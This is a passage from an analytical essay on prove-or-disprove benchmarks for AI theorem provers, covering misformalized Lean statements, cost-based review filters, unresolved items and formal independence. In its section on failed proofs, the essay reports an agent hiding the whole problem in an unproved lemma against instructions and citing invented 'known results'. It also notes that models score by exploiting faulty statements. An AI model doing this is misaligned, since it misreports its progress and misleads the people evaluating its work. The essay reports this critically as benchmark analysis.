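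None of these three pipelines has yet used a prove-or-disprove task in place of its truth filter. AlphaProof Nexus comes closer, since AlphaProof can disprove the smaller claims it gets from Gemini, giving Gemini feedback that its plan won't work.

### Finding the hard items

Generating more statements eventually produces hard ones, but finding them can take a lot of sifting. In a side project of the Equational Theories Project, contributors searched all 298,012,537 laws that use ◇ at most eight times for single laws that exactly describe division in a group. Simple tests and a collection of counterexamples cut these to 213 candidates. Prover9 showed that 179 of them do describe division. For another 21, the contributors could show this only for finite magmas. They found neither a proof nor a counterexample for the last 13, even with runs of up to ten hours.

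Many statements remain unexplored even among shorter laws. Adding the 57,882 laws that use ◇ exactly five times to the original list would give 3.9 billion ordered pairs. Researchers are still working on the difficult ones. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 new classifications of five-operation laws whose finite magmas all have just one element, although larger infinite ones exist.

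A test-maker could run low-compute proof and counterexample searches on billions of such pairs and keep the ones neither search settles. Both searches matter because, after a proof search alone, most of the remaining pairs would be false implications that a table with two or three elements refutes.

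## How often does a resolution settle the wrong statement?

The Equational Theories Project left little room for mistranslation, since a law is already a formula. Most open conjectures are first stated in English, and the Lean version may mean something else. The kernel only checks the proof against the Lean version, so a system that settles that version gets credit whether or not it matches the original conjecture.

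Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the Lean statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This would be another unsolvable item in a proving test, but in a prove-or-disprove test a system can score a point with a one-line disproof.

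Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The Lean version of the problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence, which it expressed as "no number below N is a period". But shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period and no positive N could meet the condition. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, which made the statement trivial to prove.

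When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected faulty items in ordinary proving benchmarks, some scores rose and others fell. In a prove-or-disprove test, faulty statements that are easy to disprove and those that are easy to prove both raise the score, so their effects don't offset each other.

Some faults don't make the item easier. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* discusses a textbook exercise about spaces over the real or complex numbers, whose published Lean version covered only the complex case. A proof of that version may be hard to find, but it settles only half of the exercise.

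### Faulty items in *OEIS Open*

*OEIS Open* contains faulty items, even though conjectures about integer sequences should be among the easiest to translate. They mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, whereas a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, according to Xena. Readers of SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences, pointed out two of the faulty items when Adamczewski (2026) shared the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* there.

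One conjecture is that a(n) is defined for every positive integer n. The Lean version covers every natural number, including 0, and a model refuted it with n = 0 for about $1. Adamczewski had a second AI model explain the accepted proofs in ordinary language, and its explanation noted that this proof doesn't refute the original conjecture.

The other item concerns A379240, a sequence that sorts the whole numbers into groups and gives each group a label. Antti Karttunen conjectured in 2024 that two numbers share a label exactly when each of three other sequences has the same value at both. The disproof uses 56 and 60, which A379240 puts in different groups, although in the Lean version the three sequences have the values 92, 4 and 2 at both numbers. Karttunen replied within hours that the disproof was certainly false, because the AI had confused one of the three sequences, A376418, with A129251.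 Adamczewski explained that the proof was valid and the Lean statement was wrong.

The formal statement about A145062 was wrong in the other direction. Neil Sloane conjectured in 2016 that this sequence matches one shown in a figure by Zhang, apart from a shift in the numbering. The Lean version used A145062 itself as the definition of Zhang's sequence, so the statement became that A145062 equals a shifted copy of itself. This is true with a shift of 0, and a model proved it for $3.

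A similar fault is harder to spot in A383466, which counts the regions that n five-pointed stars can cut the plane into. If the stars have the same size and centre, the maximum is 10n² − 5n + 2, which gives 7 for a single star. Scott Shannon and Sloane conjectured that allowing other sizes and centres doesn't increase it. The Lean version represents each arrangement by a number C, without defining any stars, and defines the number of regions as the smaller of C and 10n² − 5n + 2, so no arrangement can exceed the conjectured maximum. Adamczewski's table of results labels the accepted proof "definitional".

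### What the checks catch

Tsoukalas and colleagues used test lemmas that compare only the first terms of each Lean sequence with the OEIS. In these four items, the fault seems to lie outside those terms, in the range of n, the definition of another sequence, or the way the statement counts regions.

According to Adamczewski, the human review of AlphaProof Nexus's 44 resolutions found no misformalizations. But the error rate may be well above zero, because Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only conjectures that passed the review, and others may have failed it. It seems likely that some did, because the Lean version of A145062 is so trivial that it would be strange if AlphaProof Nexus hadn't proved it.

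Reviewers can also find that the original question was unclear. On two Erdős problems, the system first found proofs that used ordinary density. The wording was then changed to "lower density" for one and "upper density" for the other, and the system resolved the new versions too. It also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, about whether two families of functions coincide, but only for real-valued functions. Green replied that he had meant complex values. The system couldn't immediately solve that version, but it later proved that a counterexample suggested by numerical experiments was correct. If the written problem allowed both readings, comparing the Lean code with it would not have shown which one Green meant.

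Careful review matters more on a hard benchmark, because each faulty item has a bigger effect on the score. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, where Bloom reviewed the new translations, one undeserved point would have raised the best model's score by half.

#### Models as reviewers

Expert review is slow, so some projects use language models instead. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 398 theorems from recent computer science papers and used AI to translate them into Lean. Once a statement compiled, a model translated it back into English without seeing the original. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then both had to agree that the English translation matched the original and that the Lean statement wasn't trivial or contradictory.

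This left 221 statements, or 56%. Yang and colleagues still call them provisional, and they didn't use them for their main results. (It's hard to tell how many mistranslations the two models caught, since some of the other 177 theorems may never have had a Lean version that compiled.)

#### The $5 rule

As an easier filter, Adamczewski suggests being sceptical of any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, because settling an open conjecture should take more effort than finding a loophole usually does. Adamczewski's "vague impression" is that if a resolution cost more than a few dollars, the statement has a pretty good chance of being right.

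This filter is blunt. It casts doubt on at least 68 (44%) of the 153 conjectures resolved by Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. Adamczewski lists the 100 most expensive resolutions, 15 of which cost $4 or less after rounding, and the 53 unlisted ones can't have cost more than those 15. If all 68 were faulty, Opus 4.8's score would drop from 30% to about 16%.

That is surely too pessimistic, because some of the conjectures that were resolved cheaply were just easy. Michael Engling conjectured in 2011 that the proper divisors of an even perfect number n have exactly n different sums. For example, the proper divisors of 6 are 1, 2 and 3, which give every sum from 1 to 6. A model proved the conjecture for $3 using the known formula for even perfect numbers, and nothing about the proof looks suspicious.

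The rule also misses faults. It doesn't flag the proof about stars, which cost $10. The disproof of A379240 cost less than $1 in one run but $6 in another, so whether the rule flags it depends on the run. Cost is a reasonable way to decide what to review first, but it can't replace the review.

### How common faulty statements are

Nobody has counted the faulty items in *OEIS Open*, but there are counts for other collections of Lean statements.

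Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, including forks and ports, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks look for risky patterns, such as unguarded subtraction or division. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers and 2/0 as 0, so a statement with one of these patterns may not mean what it seems to. The checks ignore a pattern if simple tactics can prove it is harmless.

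The programs reported 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but for 398 the program had machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. This is not an error rate of 4%, because the same problem can appear in several versions, which inflates the count, and the programs can't detect a statement that is sensible but differs in meaning from the original.

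Audits that also check meaning find far more errors. *Ground False*, another 2026 audit, found that of 367 statements from ProofNet, a collection of textbook exercises, 104 (28%) were false and another 100 (27%) weren't false but still didn't match the exercise. In a prove-or-disprove test built from these statements, a system could score up to 28% by disproving the false ones, without solving a single exercise. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) had found mistakes in only 118 of 371 ProofNet entries (32%), although it combined three rounds of manual checking with searches for proofs and counterexamples. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%, and *Ground False* attributes most of this variation to how carefully people prepared each benchmark.

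#### Geometry problems that a system could prove or refute

These audits count faulty statements, not faulty resolutions. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, provide data on resolutions. They had Opus 4.8 translate 200 geometry problems into Lean, with automatic repairs guided by the compiler and by a model that judged the meaning. Three experts then voted on whether each statement was faithful to the original. Separately, a system based on GPT-5.6 Sol had two hours to prove or refute each statement:

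| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |

The originals are classical theorems and exercises, mostly from competitions, so they should all be true. A refutation therefore almost certainly means that the Lean statement is wrong, even if the experts approved it. If we count every refutation this way, 62 of the 190 resolutions, or about a third, settled the wrong statement (all 45 refutations and 17 of the 145 proofs).

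The experts had approved 22 of the 45 refuted statements, so human review missed about half of the faults that a counterexample later exposed. Many of these faults are hard for a person to see. In one problem from the 2007 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), ABCD is a parallelogram. Readers assume that its corners don't all lie on one line, but the Lean version didn't require this. The system refuted the Lean version by placing all four corners on one line, with B and C at the same point.

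A third is probably too high for most other subjects. Geometry problems rely on a diagram for conditions the text leaves out, whereas the OEIS usually defines a sequence by an explicit rule. Disproofs of open conjectures can also be genuine. One model refuted a conjecture of Zhi-Wei Sun by showing that 800,322,180 can't be written in the required form. So the rate for *OEIS Open* is probably well below a third, but without a review of all 147 resolutions, any specific figure would be a guess.

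### Do the rankings survive?

Adamczewski accepts that some conjectures in *OEIS Open* are probably misformalized, but argues that the benchmark is still useful for comparing models. Faulty items are probably easier than the rest, and seem unlikely to give one model a strong advantage over another.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose that a fraction m of the items is faulty, that every model resolves all of these, and that a model resolves a fraction a of the sound items. Its score is then

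m + (1 − m)a.

With m = 10%, a model that resolves 30% of the sound items scores 37%, and one that resolves 20% scores 28%. The ranking is still correct, and the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9. But both scores are too high, the stronger model's by 7 points and the weaker model's by 8.

The assumption that every model finds every fault is the weak point. The cost of finding one differed at least sixfold between the two runs on A379240, and a difference that large could matter with a small budget. A model trained to look for loopholes would also have an advantage over one that tries to solve the conjecture the author intended.

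Faulty items matter more when the lead between two models is small. On the full set, Opus 4.8 resolved about 20 more conjectures than GPT-5.5. Faulty items could explain that lead only if Opus had resolved that many more of them, which seems unlikely because the typical fault costs a few dollars to exploit. On the Lite set, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by a single conjecture, so one faulty item could account for the difference.

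An error in a formal statement matters much more for a claim of discovery than for a ranking. A ranking averages over many items, but the claim that AI has settled a particular conjecture depends on one Lean statement. OEIS editors have started to add the benchmark's results to the database, where a faulty result could mislead anyone who looks up the sequence. Karttunen advised people to check the claims by hand before announcing that their favourite conjecture had been proved or disproved.

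### Disproofs as a way to find mistakes

In a proving test, a false statement looks the same as a hard one, since every system fails on both. A disproof shows the statement is false and often shows what to fix. For example, a counterexample at n = 0 suggests that someone left out the word "positive", and one that uses a flattened parallelogram suggests a missing condition on the corners.

Shen and colleagues used refutations in this way. Their system proved 29 of the 43 older IMO problems in the set and refuted the Lean versions of the other 14. Experts added the missing conditions, and the system then proved all 14 corrected statements. It also refuted two of the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, a benchmark from another group.

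D. S. McNeil, who found the n = 0 case, suggested a separate category, besides "proved" and "disproved", for resolutions in which the AI recognizes that something has gone wrong. The score shouldn't depend on this label, because a model can miss a fault or wrongly report one, but the label would help a reviewer decide where to look.

A test-maker can also wait until after the run and review only the resolved items. For Opus 4.8, that means reading 147 statements instead of 492. Some of the other 345 may be faulty too, but the model got no points for them.

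## Which items stay unresolved, and what does that show?

Claude Opus 4.8 left 345 of the 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open* unresolved. All of them score zero, but a system can fail to resolve an item for at least six different reasons:

| Cause | Would a larger budget help? | How could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics is too hard for the system | Perhaps | Only from a later success by this or another system |
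| The system found an argument but didn't finish writing it in Lean | Usually | An expert finds a correct argument in the transcript |
| The argument needs a theorem that Mathlib lacks | Yes, if the system can prove that theorem too | An expert confirms that the theorem exists and is missing |
| The budget ran out just before a solution | Yes | A longer run succeeds |
| The checker ran out of time or memory | No | The checker's log shows it |
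| The statement is independent of Lean's axioms | No | A mathematician proves that it's independent |

The only cause of failure that a reader can clearly identify from a log is a checker failure, which is rare (Opus 4.8 lost two valid proofs this way). Logs also record when the budget ran out, but that happens in nearly every failed attempt, because the agent keeps working until it succeeds or hits a limit. The entry is the same whether the system was close to finishing or never had a useful idea. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in GPT-6 Astra's run on *FrontierMath Erdős*, all 66 attempts without a counted resolution reached the $300 limit.

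To tell the other causes apart, somebody has to read the failed attempts or run the system again.

### What failed proofs look like

Tsoukalas and colleagues took a random sample of the problems AlphaProof Nexus hadn't solved and read its highest-rated proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still have gaps marked `sorry`.

The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one gap. It wrote a helper lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, left the lemma unproved, and derived the theorem from it. Here is an invented example for Goldbach's conjecture:

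```lean
theorem key_step (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (n - p) := by
  sorry

theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n := by
  intro n h he
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hq⟩ := key_step n h he
  exact ⟨p, n - p, hp, hq, by have := hq.two_le; omega⟩
```

The one remaining `sorry` is in `key_step`, which is Goldbach's conjecture again with q written as n − p, so the file only looks nearly finished. The agent restated the conjecture even though Tsoukalas and colleagues had explicitly told it not to.

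For several problems, the best sketches relied on unproved lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature. The researchers checked these results and found that the agent had invented them. So when the last gap in a file is labelled "known result", it is hard to tell whether the system has solved the problem except for a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, or has made the theorem up.

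In both patterns the agent lacked the main idea, so the mathematics was the obstacle. But this evidence comes from one agent from early 2026, and newer models may fail differently.

An item can also stay unresolved because its proof hasn't been formalized. When OpenAI released its 372 results in October, only 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them. In a prove-or-disprove test held that day, the other 58% would have counted as unresolved despite their written arguments. But some of those arguments may be wrong or incomplete. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presented 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

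There is less evidence on how often items stay unresolved because Mathlib lacks a needed theorem. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that their agents succeeded mainly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed. But the Erdős and OEIS lists consist mostly of combinatorics and number theory, so most successes would have come from those fields anyway. A cleaner test would give a system the same conjecture twice, once without the missing theorem and once with it added to the library.

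### How much does a larger budget help?

For *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski recorded how much each attempt had spent when it succeeded, so a single run gives a rough estimate of the results at smaller budgets. The estimate is rough because the agents may adjust their spending to the budget they are given. The share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau.

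On such a curve, raising the budget from $2 to $20 resolves about as many additional conjectures as raising it from $20 to $200. Doubling the budget adds about three percentage points, whatever the starting budget. Opus 4.8 resolved 30% at $50. If the trend continued, it would resolve about three of every 70 remaining conjectures at $100 and about ten at $500. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the Lite set at $200 per conjecture, and on the same trend it would need $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54% and $20,000 to reach 64%.

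Opus 4.8 reached 30% at $50 on all 492 conjectures, and a newer model reached 44% at $200 on 100 of them. Quadrupling the budget should add only about six points, so the newer model and the different sample probably account for the rest of the 14-point difference.

Retrying a single problem follows a different pattern. Tsoukalas and colleagues divided their basic agent's 100 attempts at each of the nine Erdős statements into groups of one, three, six or ten and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it succeeded. Larger groups succeeded more often, but with diminishing returns, as you'd expect from independent attempts. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, three have a 66% chance, six have 88% and ten have 97%, so the last four attempts add only nine percentage points.

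#### Repeated attempts on Bloom's problems

After the benchmark run on *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some of them with larger budgets or a different agent configuration. The totals, including the benchmark run, were:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
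| #1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | none | 0 of 172 | |

(The seven conjectures missing from the table didn't get a second completed attempt.)

Costs vary a lot even when the model always succeeds. The cheapest disproof of #74 cost $47 and took five hours, and the most expensive cost $271 and took 19 hours. With a budget of $100, the model would have resolved #74 in only two of its six attempts.

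Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, that a graph with enough lines must contain every tree of a given size, where a tree is a connected graph without loops. Astra proved it in one attempt out of three. If Astra's chance of success on each attempt was one in three, two attempts would both fail 44% of the time, and the problem would then look just like the 56 conjectures in the last row.

It is unlikely that many of those 56 are also within reach at this level of spending. They had about three attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. If three of them had been as tractable as #548, with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, the chance of missing all three would have been only about 3%. The average chance of success per attempt is very likely below 2%.

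All these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That run had already resolved #1, #74 and #126, if we ignore the $300 limit, so the additional $200,000 or so bought two new resolutions. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly conclude that spending more finds more, but on these problems it added very few resolutions for the money. Their attempts varied both the length and the number of runs at once, so they don't show which is the better use of extra money. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of that question.

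### Explaining a failure earns nothing

A system gets no credit for proving that an obscure conjecture C implies a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, even though this would explain why C is hard to prove.

A proof that C implies the Collatz conjecture explains only the failure to prove C, because C could still be false and easy to refute. If Collatz also implies C, the two are equivalent, and a disproof of C would refute Collatz. Proving or disproving C is then at least as hard as doing the same for Collatz.

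*OEIS Open* contains two reductions that do earn a point, because Zhi-Wei Sun posed the reductions themselves as conjectures. One concerns writing a number n as p + q if n is even, or as p + 2q if n is odd, where p and q are primes, p > q, and p − 6 and q + 6 are also prime. Sun conjectured in 2012 that if this is possible for every even n above 8,012 and every odd n above 15,727, then Goldbach's conjecture and its counterpart for odd numbers (Lemoine's conjecture) are true, and infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 6.

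A model proved this at a cost of $4. For large even numbers, the hypothesis is a stronger form of Goldbach's conjecture, and the proof checks the smaller even numbers directly. The hypothesis also implies that there are arbitrarily large primes p for which p − 6 is also prime.

If the item had been the hypothesis itself, nobody could have proved it without also proving Goldbach's conjecture. The same insight would have scored nothing, and the item would probably have stayed unresolved. Besides proofs and disproofs, a test-maker could accept a proof that the item implies one of a fixed list of famous conjectures. Lean could check these proofs without human judges, though somebody would have to choose the list. Such results would need to be counted separately because they leave the original conjecture open.

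### Statements that have no proof in either direction

Some statements can't be resolved with any budget because they are *independent*, meaning that they have neither a proof nor a disproof from the given set of axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements are unavoidable. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the theorem applies to any axioms that are free of contradictions, cover basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a program.

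If Lean proves nothing false, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from its axioms. This follows from Alan Turing's result that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose Lean's axioms were enough to prove either "P stops" or "P never stops" for every program P. A program could then generate all possible Lean proofs one after another until it found a proof of one or the other. It would always find one, and its answer would be correct because Lean proves nothing false. Turing's result rules out such a program, so for some P, Lean can prove neither statement.

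Any such P never stops. If it did, a record of its run would prove that it does.

#### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known independent statement is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the hypothesis is that no set has a size strictly in between. Gödel proved that the usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that they can't prove it either.

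Mathematicians could settle the question by adopting a new axiom, but they don't agree on one. *Paul Cohen 2* (Elwes, 2007) explains that most of them accept the axiom of choice but not the continuum hypothesis, though both are independent of the more basic axioms. Lean's three standard axioms likewise include choice but not the continuum hypothesis.

Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC. Mario Carneiro showed in a 2019 thesis that Lean's logic is as strong as ZFC together with, for each number n, the assumption that there are n *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. This extra strength lets Lean prove, for example, that ZFC is free of contradictions. Lean still can't prove or disprove the continuum hypothesis, because Gödel's and Cohen's methods also work when inaccessible cardinals exist, so the hypothesis would stay unresolved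 forever as a prove-or-disprove item.

An independent statement can look like an ordinary puzzle. One example is whether, however the real numbers are coloured, there must be four different numbers of the same colour with a + b = c + d. If the number of colours is finite, there must be, because a theorem of van der Waerden provides four evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and the outer two have the same sum as the inner two (1 + 4 = 2 + 3). *A Statement in Combinatorics that is Independent of ZFC* (2012) recounts Erdős's result for infinitely many colours, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He showed that four such numbers must exist exactly when the continuum hypothesis is false, so this version of the puzzle is independent, like the continuum hypothesis.

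#### Why nobody can filter them all out

No program can decide for every statement whether it is independent, so a test-maker can't rely on one to remove all independent items beforehand. If such a program existed, you could find out whether any program P stops by using it to check whether "P stops" is independent. If the statement is independent, P never stops, as shown above. If it isn't, a long enough search will find a proof or a disproof. Either way you'd learn whether P stops, but Turing showed that no program can determine this for every P.

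A Lean proof also can't show that an item is independent of Lean's axioms. Contradictory axioms prove every statement, so a proof that Lean can't prove some statement would also show that Lean's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can prove that its axioms are consistent only if they aren't. A system could at most prove "if Lean's axioms are consistent, this item is independent", which earns no credit under the current scoring rule.

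#### Independent but true

Many conjectures have the form "every n passes this test", where a program can carry out the test for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture is one, since a program can check whether a given even number is the sum of two primes by trying all pairs of smaller primes. If a statement of this form is false, some n fails the test, and running the test on that n gives a disproof. An independent statement has no disproof, so if it has this form, it must be true. Anyone who showed that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of Lean's axioms would therefore have proved it, using assumptions that go beyond Lean's.

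A claim that something exists is instead false if it's independent, provided a program could check any example. One of Bloom's 68 conjectures is that every whole number belongs to at least one of a finite set of repeating patterns, such as "every third number" or "every fifth number starting from 2", whose step sizes are different odd numbers above 1. A program could check such a set, so if the conjecture is independent, no such set exists and the conjecture is false. For claims about infinity, independence often doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. Another of the 68 is that φ(n) = φ(n + 1) for infinitely many n, where φ(n) counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor above 1 with n. No single value of n could prove or refute this conjecture.

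The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, on colouring the plane, is a less obvious example. Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved in 1951 that, given the axiom of choice, six colours are enough for the plane if they are enough for every finite set of points. A program can, in principle, check all sets of a given size, because this means solving polynomial equations. So if "six colours are enough" is independent of Lean's axioms, it's true, and the minimum number of colours is five or six, even though Lean can't prove that six are enough.

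#### How many Erdős problems are independent?

The public database of Erdős problems gives each one a status, and Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted the problems by status as of 17 October. Of 1,221 problems, three were independent of ZFC. Mathematicians had ruled out a proof from ZFC for three more and a disproof for another six. These 12 problems make up 1% of the total.

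In Problem 474, for example, Erdős asked whether you can colour the points of the plane with three colours so that every uncountable set of a certain kind contains points of every colour. He proved that you can if the continuum hypothesis holds. Saharon Shelah later proved that the opposite answer is also consistent with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Since neither answer contradicts the axioms, the axioms can't settle the question.

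Such results are common among Erdős's problems about infinite sets. In 1967, he and András Hajnal compiled a list of 82 problems, mostly of this kind, and *The Erdős-Hajnal problem list* (Komjáth, 2024) updates it. Problem 69 asks whether a certain kind of graph with uncountably many points must contain an uncountable set of points that are all joined to each other. *Notes on Some Erdős–Hajnal Problems* (Komjáth, 2021) proves that both answers are consistent.

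The database also identifies some open problems that can't be independent. Eight have the status "decidable", which means that a finite computation would settle them. That doesn't make them easy. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, suggests that the computation for problem 580 may be "galactic", so a system could fail on it forever in practice although a proof or disproof certainly exists. (Bloom warns in the same discussion that the statuses are only summaries and sometimes somewhat arbitrary.)

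The 1% is a lower bound, because nobody knows how many of the 593 problems listed as completely open are independent of ZFC. But the problems known to be independent mostly involve uncountable sets, while nearly all OEIS conjectures and most of Bloom's 68 are about whole numbers or finite graphs. Logicians can construct independent statements about whole numbers, but no famous conjecture in number theory has turned out to be independent. Independence is therefore unlikely to explain any particular failure on these benchmarks.

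### What silence is evidence of

An unresolved item mainly shows that a particular system is unlikely to resolve it within a particular budget, and it shows much less if the budget isn't reported. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. That average covers only the problems with results, so it doesn't show how much computing went into the other 3,600 or so.

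Failure by several models is stronger evidence than failure by one, but weaker than it would be if the failures were independent, because models tend to fail on the same items. At $50 per conjecture, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 30%, 26% and 22% of *OEIS Open*. If their successes had been independent, together they would have resolved about 60% of the set, or 293 conjectures. Adamczewski counted only 160 across all experiments, including the more expensive ones on the Lite set. So whether an item gets resolved depends much more on the item than on the model or on luck. The shared obstacle could be hard mathematics, a gap in Mathlib, or a technique that none of the models can use well, and the count doesn't show which.

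A stronger model can overcome that obstacle quickly. Epoch AI counted 17 conjectures from Bloom's list as solved by 29 October, including 12 besides the five that Astra had resolved. At most seven of these 12 can be outside the 56 that Astra had failed to resolve in all 172 attempts, so at least five of the 56 were solved within about two months of the benchmark's release.

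## Are disproofs easier to find than proofs?

A system may be better at disproving false conjectures than at proving true ones, or the reverse. Disproof can be easier when a single counterexample is enough. To disprove that n² + n + 41 is always prime, a system only has to find n = 40, whereas a proof of such a claim has to cover infinitely many numbers. Not every false statement can be disproved with one number, though, and even when one is enough, finding it and checking it in Lean can take a lot of computation.

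### When one example is enough

Suppose a computer can test any given number, or any given pair of numbers, in a finite time. What a proof or disproof requires then depends on how the statement combines "for every" and "there is":

| Statement | To prove it | To disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Every n passes the test | a general argument | one n that fails |
| Some n passes the test | one n that passes | a general argument |
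| For every n, there is an m such that the pair passes | a general argument | one n, plus a general argument that no m works for it |
| There is an n such that the pair passes for every m | one n, plus a general argument that every m works | a general argument |

Adamczewski and Bloom's list of 68 Erdős conjectures includes examples of the first two kinds. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice, as with 8 and 9. Problem 364 is the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful, so a single such triple would refute it. Problem 647 is the claim that there is some n above 24 for which every smaller number plus its number of divisors is at most n + 2. A single such n would prove the claim, while a disproof would have to rule out every n above 24.

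A conjecture in *OEIS Open* about Sierpiński numbers belongs in the third row. An odd number k is a Sierpiński number if k · 2^m + 1 is not prime for any positive integer m. Altug Alkan conjectured in 2016 that for each number in a certain infinite list of Sierpiński numbers, the next Sierpiński number is 28 higher. If he is right, every odd k strictly between the two has an m that makes k · 2^m + 1 prime.

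A model disproved this for $3 with k = 1,813,934,020,268,071,832,273, which is 4 above a number on the list. Besides finding k, the model had to prove that k · 2^m + 1 is never prime. It showed that, for every m, at least one of eight small primes divides this number. The remainders of 2^m on division by these primes repeat every 96 steps, so checking 96 consecutive values of m covers every m.

Some statements that look mixed belong in the first row. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, also on Bloom's list, says that for every n above 2 there are three different whole numbers x, y and z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. For a given n, there is a limit to how large x, y and z can be, so a computer can check every possibility. If the conjecture is false, a single counterexample is therefore enough to disprove it.

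The counterexample also has to be finite, which isn't always possible: some false implications in the Equational Theories Project fail only in infinite magmas.

### The same task under two names

A system has the same task whether it is given a statement P or its negation, "not P", because in both cases it can prove either P or "not P". Only the labels change, so a proof of P becomes a disproof of "not P".

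Felix Fröhlich conjectured in 2022 that 2 · 100,943 · 3^m − 1 is never prime for m ≥ 1. A model found that it is prime for m = 39,101, which counts as a disproof. If Fröhlich had conjectured that at least one of these numbers is prime, the same result would have counted as a proof.

People usually conjecture what they believe, so a disproof usually means that the author guessed wrong, but it doesn't show what kind of mathematics the system had to do.

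The label "disproof" can be misleading, because some disproofs require a general theorem rather than a single counterexample. The conjecture in Problem 74, on colouring graphs, has the form "for every f, there is a graph", so GPT-6 Astra had to refute it by proving a theorem about all graphs of a certain kind. Problem 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums, is similar, because Erdős did not specify the constant and no single set rules out every constant.

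Astra's five results on Bloom's list are three proofs and two disproofs, but none relies on a single finite example. It is therefore more informative to classify results by whether the theorem the system proved rests on a specific example or a general argument than to classify them as proofs or disproofs.

### Proofs and disproofs in *OEIS Open*

In the nine runs that Adamczewski made on *OEIS Open Lite* to compare versions of the agent, roughly half of the resolutions were disproofs. (This doesn't give separate success rates for true and false conjectures, because nobody knows how many of the unresolved ones are true.)

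Sorted by cost and direction, the 100 most expensive of the 153 resolutions by Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 are:

| Cost | Proofs | Disproofs |
|---|---|---|
| $86 to $130 | 5 | 0 |
| $20 to $56 | 17 | 12 |
| $10 to $19 | 25 | 5 |
| $3 to $9 | 29 | 7 |
| Total | 76 | 24 |

The five most expensive resolutions are all proofs, and the most expensive disproof cost $56. This is only weak evidence that proofs are harder, because if you shuffled the 76 proofs and 24 disproofs at random, the top five would all be proofs about a quarter of the time. Four of the five also concern similar conjectures by Peter Bala. Opus had a limit of $50 per conjecture, so every resolution that cost more comes from Fable 5's attempts on the Lite set.

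The median disproof probably cost less than the median proof. Within the list, the median cost is higher for disproofs, at about $21 compared with about $10 for proofs, but the list leaves out the 53 cheapest resolutions, most of which are probably disproofs. If disproofs made up 45% of the 153 resolutions, as the Lite runs suggest, there would be 69 of them. Only 24 are on the list, so the other 45 would be among the 53 cheapest. The median disproof would then have cost at most $3, compared with about $10 for the median proof. The median disproof would still be among the 53 cheapest as long as disproofs made up more than a third of all resolutions.

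So most disproofs were probably much cheaper than most proofs. But some of them, like the one that used n = 0, refute a bad translation of the conjecture instead of the conjecture itself. Without a review of the cheap disproofs in *OEIS Open*, we can't tell whether they were cheap because false conjectures are easy to refute or because bad translations are.

#### Examples and general arguments

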